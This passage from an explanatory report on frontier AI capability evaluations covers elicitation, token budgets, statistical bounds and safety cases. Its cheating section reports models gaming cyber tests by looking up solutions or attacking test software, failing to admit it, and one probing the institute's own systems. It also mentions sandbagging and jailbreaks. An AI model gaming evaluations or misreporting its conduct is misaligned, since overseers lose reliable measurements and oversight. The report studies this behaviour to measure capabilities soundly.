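1. Establish a baseline. Staff need a result from a suitable starting setup, or they can't tell whether a change has helped.
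2. Choose a specific type of analysis for the experiment.
3. Run a pilot study, which can expose a broken tool or an unclear task before staff pay for the full experiment.
4. Keep the tasks used for tuning separate from those used for the final score, and take account of differences between the two sets.
5. Find and repair gross failures, such as an agent that can't run its commands.
6. Check that the agent has suitable tools and uses them properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help, including asking the model to reason step by step.
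7. Report the results in a common format, including changes that made no difference, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

The fourth step guards against overstating what a model can do. If staff keep changing a prompt until the model passes a particular set of tasks, the prompt may work only on those tasks. The score will then be higher than the model would achieve on similar new tasks. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which cites AISI's protocol, calls tuning on the final test data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

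The network suggests that evaluators divide the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for exploring the model's behaviour, 70–80% of the tasks for tuning, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score. Evaluators should not look at the last set until they finish tuning. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The network wrote its guide mainly for tests without agents, but says the practices apply to many agent tests too.

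This division leaves few tasks for the final score when the suite is small. With the 71 tasks of the transcript study, 14 to 21 would remain, each worth 5 to 7 percentage points. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more. An evaluator can also write extra tasks for tuning, as UK AISI did for the cyber tests of o1. In the software tests, its development set consisted of variants of tasks that were also in the final test. This is a weaker separation, because a fix for one variant is likely to help with the others.

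Thorough elicitation also makes models harder to compare. If staff give each model the prompt that suits it best, a difference in scores may come from the prompts, but a single prompt for every model may suit some of them badly. The network says that evaluators should always mark answers in the same way, but should decide how far to standardise prompts and settings based on the purpose of the test.

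### What the protocol can and cannot fix

The protocol is most useful against failures that a little more effort would fix, such as broken tool calls and badly formatted answers. Some soft refusals may also be fixable this way, since UK AISI thought that changing the agent's instructions could make models call tools more often. The protocol should also lead to better scaffolds, but staff can never be sure they have found the best one. The two-week experiment, for example, improved on what had been AISI's best scaffold.

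The institute can only partly make up for short access to a model. Staff can save time by preparing tasks in advance, starting from setups that worked on earlier models, and keeping a shared record of failed ideas. But they can't find out how the new model differs until they receive it. To get past hard refusals, they need either a version of the model without the safeguards, which only the developer can supply, or enough time to find a jailbreak.

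AISI can't fine-tune a closed model without permission, which the protocol can't provide. This also limits how AISI can counter sandbagging, because the remedy that worked for Taylor and colleagues was further training.

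## How much do scores rise when agents get more compute?

A larger token budget requires only money, unlike fine-tuning. AISI found that success rates on its cyber tasks kept rising up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and that the estimated time horizon of the strongest models grew about sevenfold when the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. On a set of healthcare questions, however, scores showed almost no improvement with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

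### Serial compute, parallel compute and compaction

Evaluators can use extra compute in two ways. Serial compute lengthens a single attempt, so the agent can explore, notice a mistake and try something else. Parallel compute adds separate attempts, each starting from scratch, which raises the chance that at least one succeeds. With 50 million tokens, an evaluator could run one long attempt or ten attempts of 5 million each. A task like The Last Ones needs the long attempt, because no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Ten short attempts are better if the agent tends to settle early on a wrong idea and stay with it.

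During a long attempt, the record of an agent's steps can outgrow the model's context window, which is the amount of text the model can take in at once. Context compaction lets the attempt continue by replacing the earlier part of the record with a summary that the model writes. In the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, the scaffold did this whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without compaction, an attempt may end because the window is full, even if most of the token budget remains.

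The scaffold resends the record at every step, so an agent whose record averages 65,000 tokens uses 10 million tokens in about 150 steps.

### The March 2026 study

For a study they published in March 2026, AISI and the security company Irregular each tested models from November 2025 and earlier on some of their own private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. AISI used compaction, and Irregular took a similar approach.

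Both older and newer models did better with more compute, but the newer ones gained more. AISI concluded that recent models could productively use token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than is typical in the field. Models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If *s(b)* is the success rate at budget *b*, and *b₀* is a smaller budget, then

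*s(b)* ≈ *s(b₀)* + *c* · log₂(*b*/*b₀*),

where *c* is the gain from one doubling. AISI gave the illustration of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. There are about 4.6 doublings between those budgets, so *c* would be about 5.4 points. A further 5.4 points would then take another 50 million tokens per attempt, as many as the whole attempt had used so far. The pattern can't continue forever, because a success rate can't exceed 100%.

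Individual attempts were still cheap. At AISI's limit, an attempt cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to about $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. Repeating the attempts makes testing expensive. At $10 an attempt, running 71 tasks ten times each would cost about $7,000 per model.

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is very high at small budgets, where agents rarely succeed, falls as the budget grows, and eventually rises again when extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants results cheaply, but it may be well below the budget at which performance peaks. With a larger budget, agents may still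 solve a few more tasks, at a higher cost for each.

AISI said it could not tell exactly how much of the gain came from the models and how much from the scaffold. It also had too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely, and warned that more attempts could shift the curves and plateaus.

### Seven benchmarks

In June 2026, McFadyen and colleagues tested whether the pattern held outside cybersecurity. Their paper covers 12 models in all, although no single benchmark includes more than ten of them. In the main experiment, they ran six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, on five public benchmarks:

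- TerminalBench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of changes to real software projects
- FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many academic subjects
- HealthBench, a set of medical conversations marked against criteria that doctors wrote.

They added earlier results from the narrow cyber suite and The Last Ones.

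The tests on all five public benchmarks used the same simple scaffold. They differed from the usual way of testing by adding larger token budgets, compaction and repeated submissions. An agent could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt, but the attempt ended early if a second language model judged that the agent was repeating itself. In half of the attempts, the agent was told after each submission whether its answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it received only an acknowledgement.

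The table compares performance at the top of each benchmark's usual budget with performance at the largest budget in the study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget, which makes the benchmarks easier to compare.

| Benchmark | Top of usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 9 points |
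| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 1 point |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 12 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 6 points |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |

Relative to the increase in tokens, scores on TerminalBench rose nearly as fast as scores on FrontierMath. TerminalBench's average gain was almost as small as HealthBench's, but its largest budget was only about 1.4 times the usual one, while HealthBench's was 625 times larger.

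The starting point also explains why the gains in AISI's July post look bigger. AISI reported that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on the two software benchmarks, without saying whether it meant percentage points or a relative increase. The gains in the table begin at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, after much of that improvement has happened. An evaluator who gives an agent 1 million tokens on these benchmarks will therefore record a score well below what it could reach with a larger budget, but 16 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro is enough to get very close.

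The FrontierMath result is less certain than the others. McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems, and the newer models may have been trained on some of the public ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the agent received feedback on whether its answers were correct and 8.3 points when it did not.

### Which curves had flattened?

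McFadyen and colleagues also measured whether performance was still rising at the largest budget. They counted growth as weak if it was below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, or about 0.3 points for the last doubling. By this standard, all ten models were still improving on the narrow cyber suite at 50 million tokens, and all six were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million. All six had levelled off on HealthBench before 16,000 tokens. Results on the other public benchmarks were mixed. On FrontierMath, for instance, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets than most of the newer ones.

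Two of the five models levelled off on The Last Ones, probably because one couldn't get any further and the other had little left to do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got stuck at a low number of steps, whereas a later version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI first tested had already completed most of the attack.

McFadyen and colleagues looked at individual tasks to see how newer models had improved. The newer models solved more tasks, and on most benchmarks they solved them more reliably, especially the harder ones. They also used fewer tokens per solution on four of the six benchmarks in this analysis, though this effect was less consistent. However, AISI reported that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the suite.

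### One long attempt or ten short ones?

Even when giving a single attempt more compute no longer raises the score, splitting the compute between several attempts may. For each public benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues compared one attempt using the largest compute budget with ten attempts sharing that budget. On HealthBench, where they counted an answer as a success if it scored above the median, splitting the budget raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam, the rate rose from 42% to 61%. The gain was 6 percentage points on TerminalBench and about 3 on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro.

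Fresh attempts found better healthcare answers where longer attempts did not, but these are Pass@10 scores, so a user would need some way to recognise the good answer. On the three benchmarks where agents work with tools in a persistent environment, splitting the compute across several attempts helped only near the largest budgets. On SWE-Bench Pro, it helped only when the total budget was at least 23 million tokens, because below that each attempt had too little compute to make progress.

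The newest models gained the least from splitting, and three of them did worse on FrontierMath with ten short attempts than with one long one. This suggests that they are better at using a long attempt, but a very long attempt may achieve little more than a series of fresh starts. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares coding agents' best submissions at different budgets, using chess-style ratings, and proves that repeated independent attempts raise the rating in proportion to the logarithm of the compute. After the first few compactions, the agents improved no faster than that.

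### Unstated limits

Readers often can't tell how much compute produced a published score. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources that reported results on their benchmarks, including developers' reports and public leaderboards. They found no token limit in 42 (69%), no time limit in 47 and no cost limit in 57. The institute's own 2024 reports on the cyber abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were among the sources with no stated token limit.

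If a report doesn't state the token limit, a poor result on SWE-Bench Pro might come from a weak model with 16 million tokens or a better one with 500,000. Both budgets are within the range evaluators commonly use.

### Longer tasks and longer horizons

One reason budgets matter is that long tasks seem to need more tokens. For its July post, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, then compared them with the time a skilled human would take. The relationship was approximately a power law:

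tokens needed ≈ *k* · *h*^*α*,

where *h* is the human time, *k* is a constant and *α* is between about 0.7 and 1.0. When *α* is 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. When it is 0.7, the task needs about 1.6 times as many. A fixed budget will therefore cut off the longest tasks first.

The evidence supports the direction of this relationship better than its exact size. AISI wrote that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. The token counts in those examples rise faster than the formula allows, since even with *α* at 1, an hour-long task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. AISI described the full analysis as forthcoming. The data also include only tasks that some agent solved, so any task that needs more tokens than anyone has tried is missing.

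Human time is a poor guide to the tokens an agent will use on a particular task, so an evaluator can't safely set the task's token budget from it alone. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) covers 500 software tasks from SWE-bench, which human experts had sorted by how long they should take. The rank correlation between these time estimates and token use was only 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement. About 7% of the tasks that experts expected to take under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task of over an hour. This is compatible with AISI's result, because the paper measured total token use, including whatever the agent wastes, while AISI looked at the successful attempt that used the fewest tokens.

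For the strongest models, AISI estimated an 80% time horizon of roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours.

Using 20 times as many tokens made the horizon about six or seven times longer. Under the power law, the horizon would have become at least 20 times longer if a lack of tokens had been the only obstacle. Either agents also fail long tasks for other reasons, or the power law poorly describes what agents need to succeed 80% of the time.

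The 14-hour figure is also less reliable than the 2-hour one. When AISI described the suite in May 2026, its longest task took an expert about 12 hours, so the 14-hour estimate probably comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the tasks that models attempted.

Some agents have used far larger token budgets. AISI cites MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models must recreate an existing program from scratch. One recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on work that would have taken a human engineer weeks, and got further than its predecessors.

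### Where more tokens changed little

The clearest counterexample in cybersecurity comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, January 2026) reports tests of two open models, called Model E and Model F. Staff from the UK, Australia and the EU ran the models on two public sets of security challenges, the harder of which was Cybench. They gave each model ten attempts per task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, then repeated some of the tests with 5 million.

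Doubling the token limit hardly changed Model E's success rate on Cybench, even though the model had used up its tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts. Both Model E and Model F had reached diminishing returns before 1 million tokens, for different reasons. Seah and colleagues found that Model E often got stuck, and that in 55% of all its attempts it restated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next. Model F usually gave up long before it reached the limit.

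These results may not apply to stronger models. In *International joint testing exercise*, its summary of the tests, AISI warned that a low limit could still hold back more capable models. It advised evaluators to check success rates at several limits on a comparable model, then set the limit beyond the point of diminishing returns. The contrast with the March study fits AISI's view that some models can use a large budget better than others.

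METR's results cast doubt on whether a larger token budget raises scores on software tasks, even for a fairly strong model. In *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), a researcher ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding scaffold, with 8 million tokens per attempt. Performance had not clearly levelled off at that limit, so the researcher repeated the test with 32 million. The preliminary time horizon "barely changed".

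One possible explanation is that the scaffold showed the agent how many tokens it had left, so the agent may have paced itself and submitted many answers near the end of its budget. With a larger budget, it could have submitted the same answers later.

Others at METR expect larger gains. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs* (joelbkr, 2026) argues that small budgets hold down scores on many benchmarks. On RE-Bench, METR's set of machine learning research tasks, scores kept improving as staff gave models more attempts, although staff had expected the improvement to level off. Single attempts usually reached a plateau, so the gains came mainly from parallel compute. joelbkr also wrote that METR did not yet know how far extra tokens could raise scores.

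Extra compute can lower a score if the model has to choose between its own answers. In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five inexpensive models up to four times their normal compute. On programming tasks, keeping whichever of two programs passed more of the public examples gained 31 correct answers out of 500 and lost none. Asking the model to pick from three programs reduced accuracy by an average of 8.6 points. The model sometimes returned no usable choice, and keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points. On a set of 30 command-line tasks, none of the three models tested with extra compute improved.

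### What makes extra compute useful

AISI thinks that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. This fits the gains in cybersecurity and the plateau on HealthBench, where the model had no tools. It doesn't explain the 8.3-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam, where models also had no tools and weren't told whether their answers were correct. Some of that gain came from the scoring, because McFadyen and colleagues gave credit for any correct submission in an attempt, even if the model later changed its answer.

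Checking also does little for a model that can't learn from the result. Model E could run commands and see their output, but it often repeated plans that had failed. The gain from more compute also depends on how large the budget already is. SWE-Bench Pro gives agents plenty of chances to test their code, but scores rose almost no further beyond 16 million tokens because the agents had already solved most of the tasks they could.

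More compute is most likely to raise a score when a capable model is working on a long task, can test its progress and has a small budget for the work. The institute's 2.5-million-token tests of recent models on its harder cyber tasks meet these conditions, so those scores are probably well below what the same models could achieve with more tokens. A similar score for an older or weaker model may already be close to the highest it could reach with more tokens and the same scaffold.

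## When is a score, or a figure built from scores, not a lower bound?

A published score can also be too high. The inequality *s* ≤ *C(R)* concerns a model's true success rate, but evaluators only measure its success rate over a limited number of attempts, which may exceed the true rate by luck. If a model cheats, some of its recorded successes don't show the ability being tested. Even if every score is a valid lower bound, a ranking or growth rate calculated from several scores can be wrong in either direction.

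### Small numbers of attempts

When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, a measured success rate of 30%. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 7% to 65%. If the true rate were 7%, evaluators would see three or more successes in ten attempts less than 3% of the time, and if it were 65%, they would see three or fewer about as rarely.

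The 30% score could be well above the true success rate. An evaluator who wants a figure that the true rate very probably exceeds can use the one-sided 95% lower confidence limit, which is about 9% for this result. Whatever the true rate is, one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack.

A series of failures also leaves the true success rate uncertain. If *p* is that rate, the chance of ten independent failures in a row is (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 26%. A result of 0 in 10 is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 26%, at the one-sided 95% level.

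UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on the same range (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). The table gives exact 95% intervals for that result and three others.

| Model | Completed attacks | Interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
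| Most reliable closed model in the Kimi K3 report | 7 of 10 | 35% to 93% |

The intervals for the two versions of Mythos Preview overlap widely. If we shuffled their nine successes at random among the 20 attempts, the two versions would differ by three or more successes about 37% of the time. AISI had better evidence that the newer version was stronger, because that version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not.

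The number of attempts can also vary within a chart. In the April comparison on The Last Ones, AISI ran three of the older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens but five times up to 100 million. The part of these models' curves that matters most for the ceiling is therefore based on a third as many attempts.

A measured score can exceed the true success rate by chance, and choosing the best of several results makes this more likely. Suppose evaluators try ten scaffolds, each with a true success rate of 30%, and run each one ten times. The highest of the ten measured rates will be about 53% on average. An evaluator who published that highest rate as a lower bound would usually be wrong. Using only new attempts to score the winning scaffold would remove the bias.

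More attempts narrow the interval, but they are expensive on long tasks. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that keeps running an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are precise or stable enough.

### Lucky answers and generous scoring

A correct answer can be a lucky guess. To guard against this, McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and they counted a task as within a model's reach only if the model succeeded in at least two independent attempts. Over five attempts, a model with a 5% chance of success on each would pass a one-success rule about 23% of the time and a two-success rule about 2% of the time.

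The stricter rule is appropriate for claims about what a model does reliably, but it is too strict for claims about what it can do occasionally.

The scoring rule can also give a model credit that a user would not benefit from. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last submission, instead of crediting any correct one, the success rate without feedback fell on most benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. It did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers. A small pilot suggested that a language model could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks by choosing among the submissions.

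A score from runs with feedback is also not a lower bound on what a user could get without feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25 percentage points when the agent learned whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when it did not. A programmer who can run tests has something close to this feedback, but a person asking an expert question usually doesn't.

### Cheating

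AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as breaking a task's rules or going outside its scope to reach the goal by a shortcut. For example, a model might search the internet for a published solution or attack the test software instead of the target. The automatic marking system may then record a success on a task that the model could not solve as intended.

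Every model that AISI checked for cheating in its cyber tests tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often. AISI took this as a sign that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, not only on its ability.

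An attempt to cheat does not raise a score if evaluators catch it. AISI says that its staff read transcripts by hand for all its published capability evaluations and that, to the best of their knowledge, no model cheated successfully in the reported results. This is good evidence that cheating has not inflated the scores much, though the reviewers could have missed a case.

The rates of attempted cheating come from a separate, automated monitor, a language model that reads each transcript and labels suspicious actions. AISI compared the monitor's labels with cases that staff had already found to estimate how often it missed one. AISI describes the rates as lower bounds because the monitor misses some cases. This description also assumes that false alarms, which raise the rates, are rarer than misses. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

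A missed case of cheating therefore makes the cheating rate too low and, if the cheating worked, the capability score too high.

Evaluators can't rely on the model to report what it did. When AISI asked models about their conduct, the models did not consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. In one case, staff had accidentally set up an impossible task, and the model persistently tried to get into the institute's own test systems. Evaluators know something has gone wrong if a model appears to solve a task with no legitimate solution, but on a solvable task they have to find out how the model got its answer.

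Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to score it. If a model solves 50 of 100 tasks without cheating, cheats on 20 and fails the other 30, its score could be 50%, 62.5% or 70%, depending on whether the evaluators count the 20 as failures, leave them out or count them as successes. The model might have solved some of the 20 if it had been unable to cheat, so 50% is the cautious choice. It is a lower bound on honest performance only if the evaluators found all the cheating.

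METR (2026) ran into this problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. On METR's standard agent setup, this model had a higher rate of detected cheating than any public model METR had tested. The estimated 50% time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Score in the 100-task example | METR's horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol | METR's 95% interval |
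|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 50% | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 62.5% | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 70% | more than 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several informative long tasks, which is why the middle interval is so wide. The highest figure was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR thought the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals, partly because of other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

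Even the lowest figure isn't a secure lower bound, because its interval goes down to 5 hours. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat, so the same model could get a different score if evaluators stated the rules differently.

### Networks without defenders

A model can get a high score without cheating and still achieve less in the real world than you would expect from the score. The ceiling *C(R)* applies to a fixed set of tasks. Attacking a monitored company network is a different task from attacking an unmonitored simulated one, so a lower bound for the simulation is not a lower bound for the company network.

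UK AISI / CAISI point out that The Last Ones, besides having no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, differs from a real network in containing an intentional attack path. The range's designers arranged the weaknesses so that each step leads to the next. A real network may have no complete path to the data an attacker wants, and an attacker can't know in advance whether one exists. The agent also starts with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to obtain.

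The same score can therefore be too low as an estimate of what a model can do on an undefended range and too high as an estimate of what it can do against a defended network. Suppose a model completes 30% of attacks on an undefended range with 100 million tokens. With more tokens, it could complete at most 60% on that range and at most 10% on a defended version. The measured 30% is then half the model's maximum on the undefended range and three times its maximum on the defended one. Testing with more tokens would bring the score closer to the first maximum but further above the second.

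*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes a test in which one AI agent attacks a simulated company network of about 20 machines while another defends it. Both agents use Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The defender gets 30 minutes to prepare before the attack, and the score is the number of machines the attacker gains full control of. The score therefore depends on the defender as well as the attacker. A stronger defender would lower the highest score the attacker could reach, even if the attacking model stayed the same.

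AISI said in April and May 2026 that it was also working on defended ranges, partly because undefended ones would soon be so easy that they would no longer distinguish the strongest models from each other.

Real attacks could also do more damage than the scores suggest. AISI notes that its narrow cyber suite covers only some of the skills relevant to real attacks. Its ranges test an agent working alone, but in a real attack a skilled person could step in when the agent got stuck. A score on these tests is neither a lower nor an upper limit on harm.

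### Models without their safeguards

AISI often switches off the developer's safeguards to measure the most a model can do. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 cyber test runs with open internet access and the developers' cyber filters disabled, and says that these conditions don't reflect how the public gets access to such models. Without the filters, a score is a closer lower bound on what the model can do for someone who can remove or get past them, but it may be far above what an ordinary customer could get.

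An attacker would have internet access, so a test without it could understate the model's ability. But an agent with internet access can also look up a solution, which makes its successes harder to interpret.

Safeguards also complicate comparisons between models. For their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI disabled the safeguards on closed American models, and found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The American models did much better. That ranking reflects ability, and it might not hold for customers using the public versions if a stronger model refused a task that Kimi K3 would attempt.

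With open models, the distinction largely disappears, because a user can often remove the safeguards with further training and the developer can't block that user afterwards. So a score from a test without safeguards is a reasonable lower bound on what anyone with the hardware and skill to run the model can get it to do.

### Comparing two lower bounds

Suppose model A scores 40 and model B scores 45 on the same test. With the best elicitation, A would reach 60 and B would reach 50. Both scores are valid lower bounds, but they put the models in the wrong order.

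Let *d* be the distance between a model's score and its ceiling. Then

*C*(A) − *C*(B) = (*s*(A) − *s*(B)) + (*d*(A) − *d*(B)).

In the example, this is (40 − 45) + (20 − 5) = 10. The ranking is correct if both models score equally far below their ceilings, however far that is. It reverses when the lower-scoring model is further below its ceiling than the other model is, by more than the gap between their scores.

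The maximum score on a test sometimes limits how much the gap between two models could change with better elicitation. UK AISI and CAISI report that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. The American models can gain at most 3.5 steps, while Kimi K3 could gain 15. Better elicitation might close the gap, but Kimi K3 would have to gain more than 11.5 steps to overtake them. A small difference between scores near the middle of a scale could be reversed much more easily.

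McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at the same budgets, across a wide range that includes large budgets. They call scores "budget-censored lower bounds" when the test stopped while more compute would still have helped. Because capability curves can cross, the order of two models compared at the same budget may change at a larger one or with a different scaffold.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, uses a comparison of this kind to estimate how many months open models trail closed ones. AISI matched each open model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 narrow cyber tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, it got about as far as Claude Opus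 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI concluded that leading open models trailed the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true lag. AISI wrote that it had probably slightly underestimated the open models, because it had not tuned its setup for them. The true lag is shorter than the estimate if better elicitation would help the open models more than the closed ones, and longer if it would help the closed models more.

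When AISI raised the budget to 50 million tokens and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models. This makes it less likely that the small token budget distorted the result for the narrow tasks, but the check doesn't test the effect of better scaffolds or fine-tuning. AISI treated the comparison on its cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

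The same token budget also costs more with some models than with others. At the prices AISI used, a 100-million-token attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. For $85, a user could buy about 185 million tokens from GLM-5.2 or more than 7 billion from DeepSeek V4-Pro. More tokens might not help a model that has stalled, but a comparison at equal cost is more relevant to an attacker with a fixed amount of money.

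### The pace of progress

A doubling time combines many scores into one figure. Evaluators plot the time horizons of the leading models against their release dates and fit an exponential curve. With only two models, released at times *t₁* and *t₂* with horizons *h₁* and *h₂*, the calculation is

doubling time = (*t₂* − *t₁*) / log₂(*h₂*/*h₁*).

Suppose that two models released a year apart have measured horizons of 30 minutes and 2 hours. The horizon has doubled twice in 12 months, so the doubling time is six months. The ceilings could imply the same pace or a very different one:

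| Older model's ceiling | Newer model's ceiling | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 months |
| 1 hour | 16 hours | 3 months |
| 2 hours | 4 hours | 12 months |

The measured horizons are valid lower bounds in every row. In the first row, the test understates both horizons by a factor of four, which has no effect on the doubling time. The estimated doubling time is wrong only if the factor differs between older and newer models.

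In the Trends Report, AISI called its eight-month doubling time for cyber tasks an estimated upper bound. For that to be true, newer models' scores must fall at least as far below their full capability, in proportion, as older models' scores do, which doesn't follow from the scores being lower bounds.

The evidence on compute supports that assumption, since newer models generally gain more from a larger budget. On SWE-bench, however, the advantage of the best scaffold over a minimal one was largest in late 2024 and seemed to shrink afterwards. If the same happened in cybersecurity, a simple scaffold held back older models more than newer ones, which would make measured progress look faster than it was.

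AISI's next estimate, in February 2026, was that the 80% time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when models that reason at length before answering first appeared. At that rate, the horizon grows about 5.9 times in a year, compared with about 2.8 times if it doubles every eight months.

The new figure is consistent with eight months being an upper bound on the doubling time, but doesn't confirm it. AISI made the earlier estimate in November 2025, so it could not include later models. The shorter doubling time may reflect a real acceleration or a different choice of models. The new figure did not come from better elicitation of the models in the earlier fit, which a direct test of the bound would require.

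AISI checked whether the February estimate depended on a single model and found that leaving out any one model gave a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is reassuring about outliers, but it would not reveal an error that grows steadily with each new generation of models, because that error would remain whichever model AISI removed. AISI also calculated a similar doubling time, 4.2 months, from METR's software tasks. The agreement makes it less likely that the trend is specific to AISI's tasks, but it doesn't show that the ceilings grew at the same rate.

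Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both the eight-month and the 4.7-month trends. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend, partly because both models were close to the limit of what its suite could measure.

In its July 2026 results, AISI found that the trend in time horizons for models released over the previous year was about 60% steeper with a budget of 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million. If the horizon doubled three times in a year at the smaller budget, it would have doubled 4.8 times at the larger one. AISI estimated that the larger budget made the newest model's horizon seven times longer. In this example, it would only have doubled the horizon of the model from a year earlier.

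Dividing 4.7 months by 1.6 to estimate the true doubling time mixes two sets of models. The 4.7-month estimate starts in late 2024 and does not include Mythos Preview or GPT-5.5, while the 60% figure compares two fits to models released in the year before July 2026. AISI did not give the resulting doubling time of about 2.9 months.

The 60% is also uncertain, because the strongest models fail too few tasks at 50 million tokens for AISI to estimate their horizons precisely. AISI used a statistical method that penalises extreme values. This makes it possible to calculate a horizon in such cases, but the choice of penalty can affect the result.

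Models may not reach their highest scores with 50 million tokens either. AISI reported that the latest models scored even higher with more than 100 million. The trend measured at larger budgets will be even steeper if the newest models continue to gain the most, and flatter if they level off while older models are still improving.

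## Can an unquantified lower bound support the conclusion that a model is safe?

An unquantified lower bound can't show on its own that a model is safe. To conclude that from a low score, evaluators also need a reason to believe that nobody likely to misuse the model could get much more out of it than they did. They can try to justify that belief by limiting the claim to particular attackers, leaving a wide margin for error or relying partly on safeguards, but each of these needs its own evidence.

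### The inability argument

An inability argument holds that a model is safe in some respect because it lacks the capability to cause the harm. In AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments*, from December 2024, the institute wrote that people make this argument implicitly whenever they use capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. Written out, it runs:

1. The model failed the test tasks.
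2. The evaluators got at least as much out of the model as any relevant attacker could.
3. Nobody could use the model to cause the harm unless it could do those tasks.
4. Therefore, no relevant attacker could use the model to cause the harm.

Line 2 is the elicitation premise and line 3 is the necessity premise.

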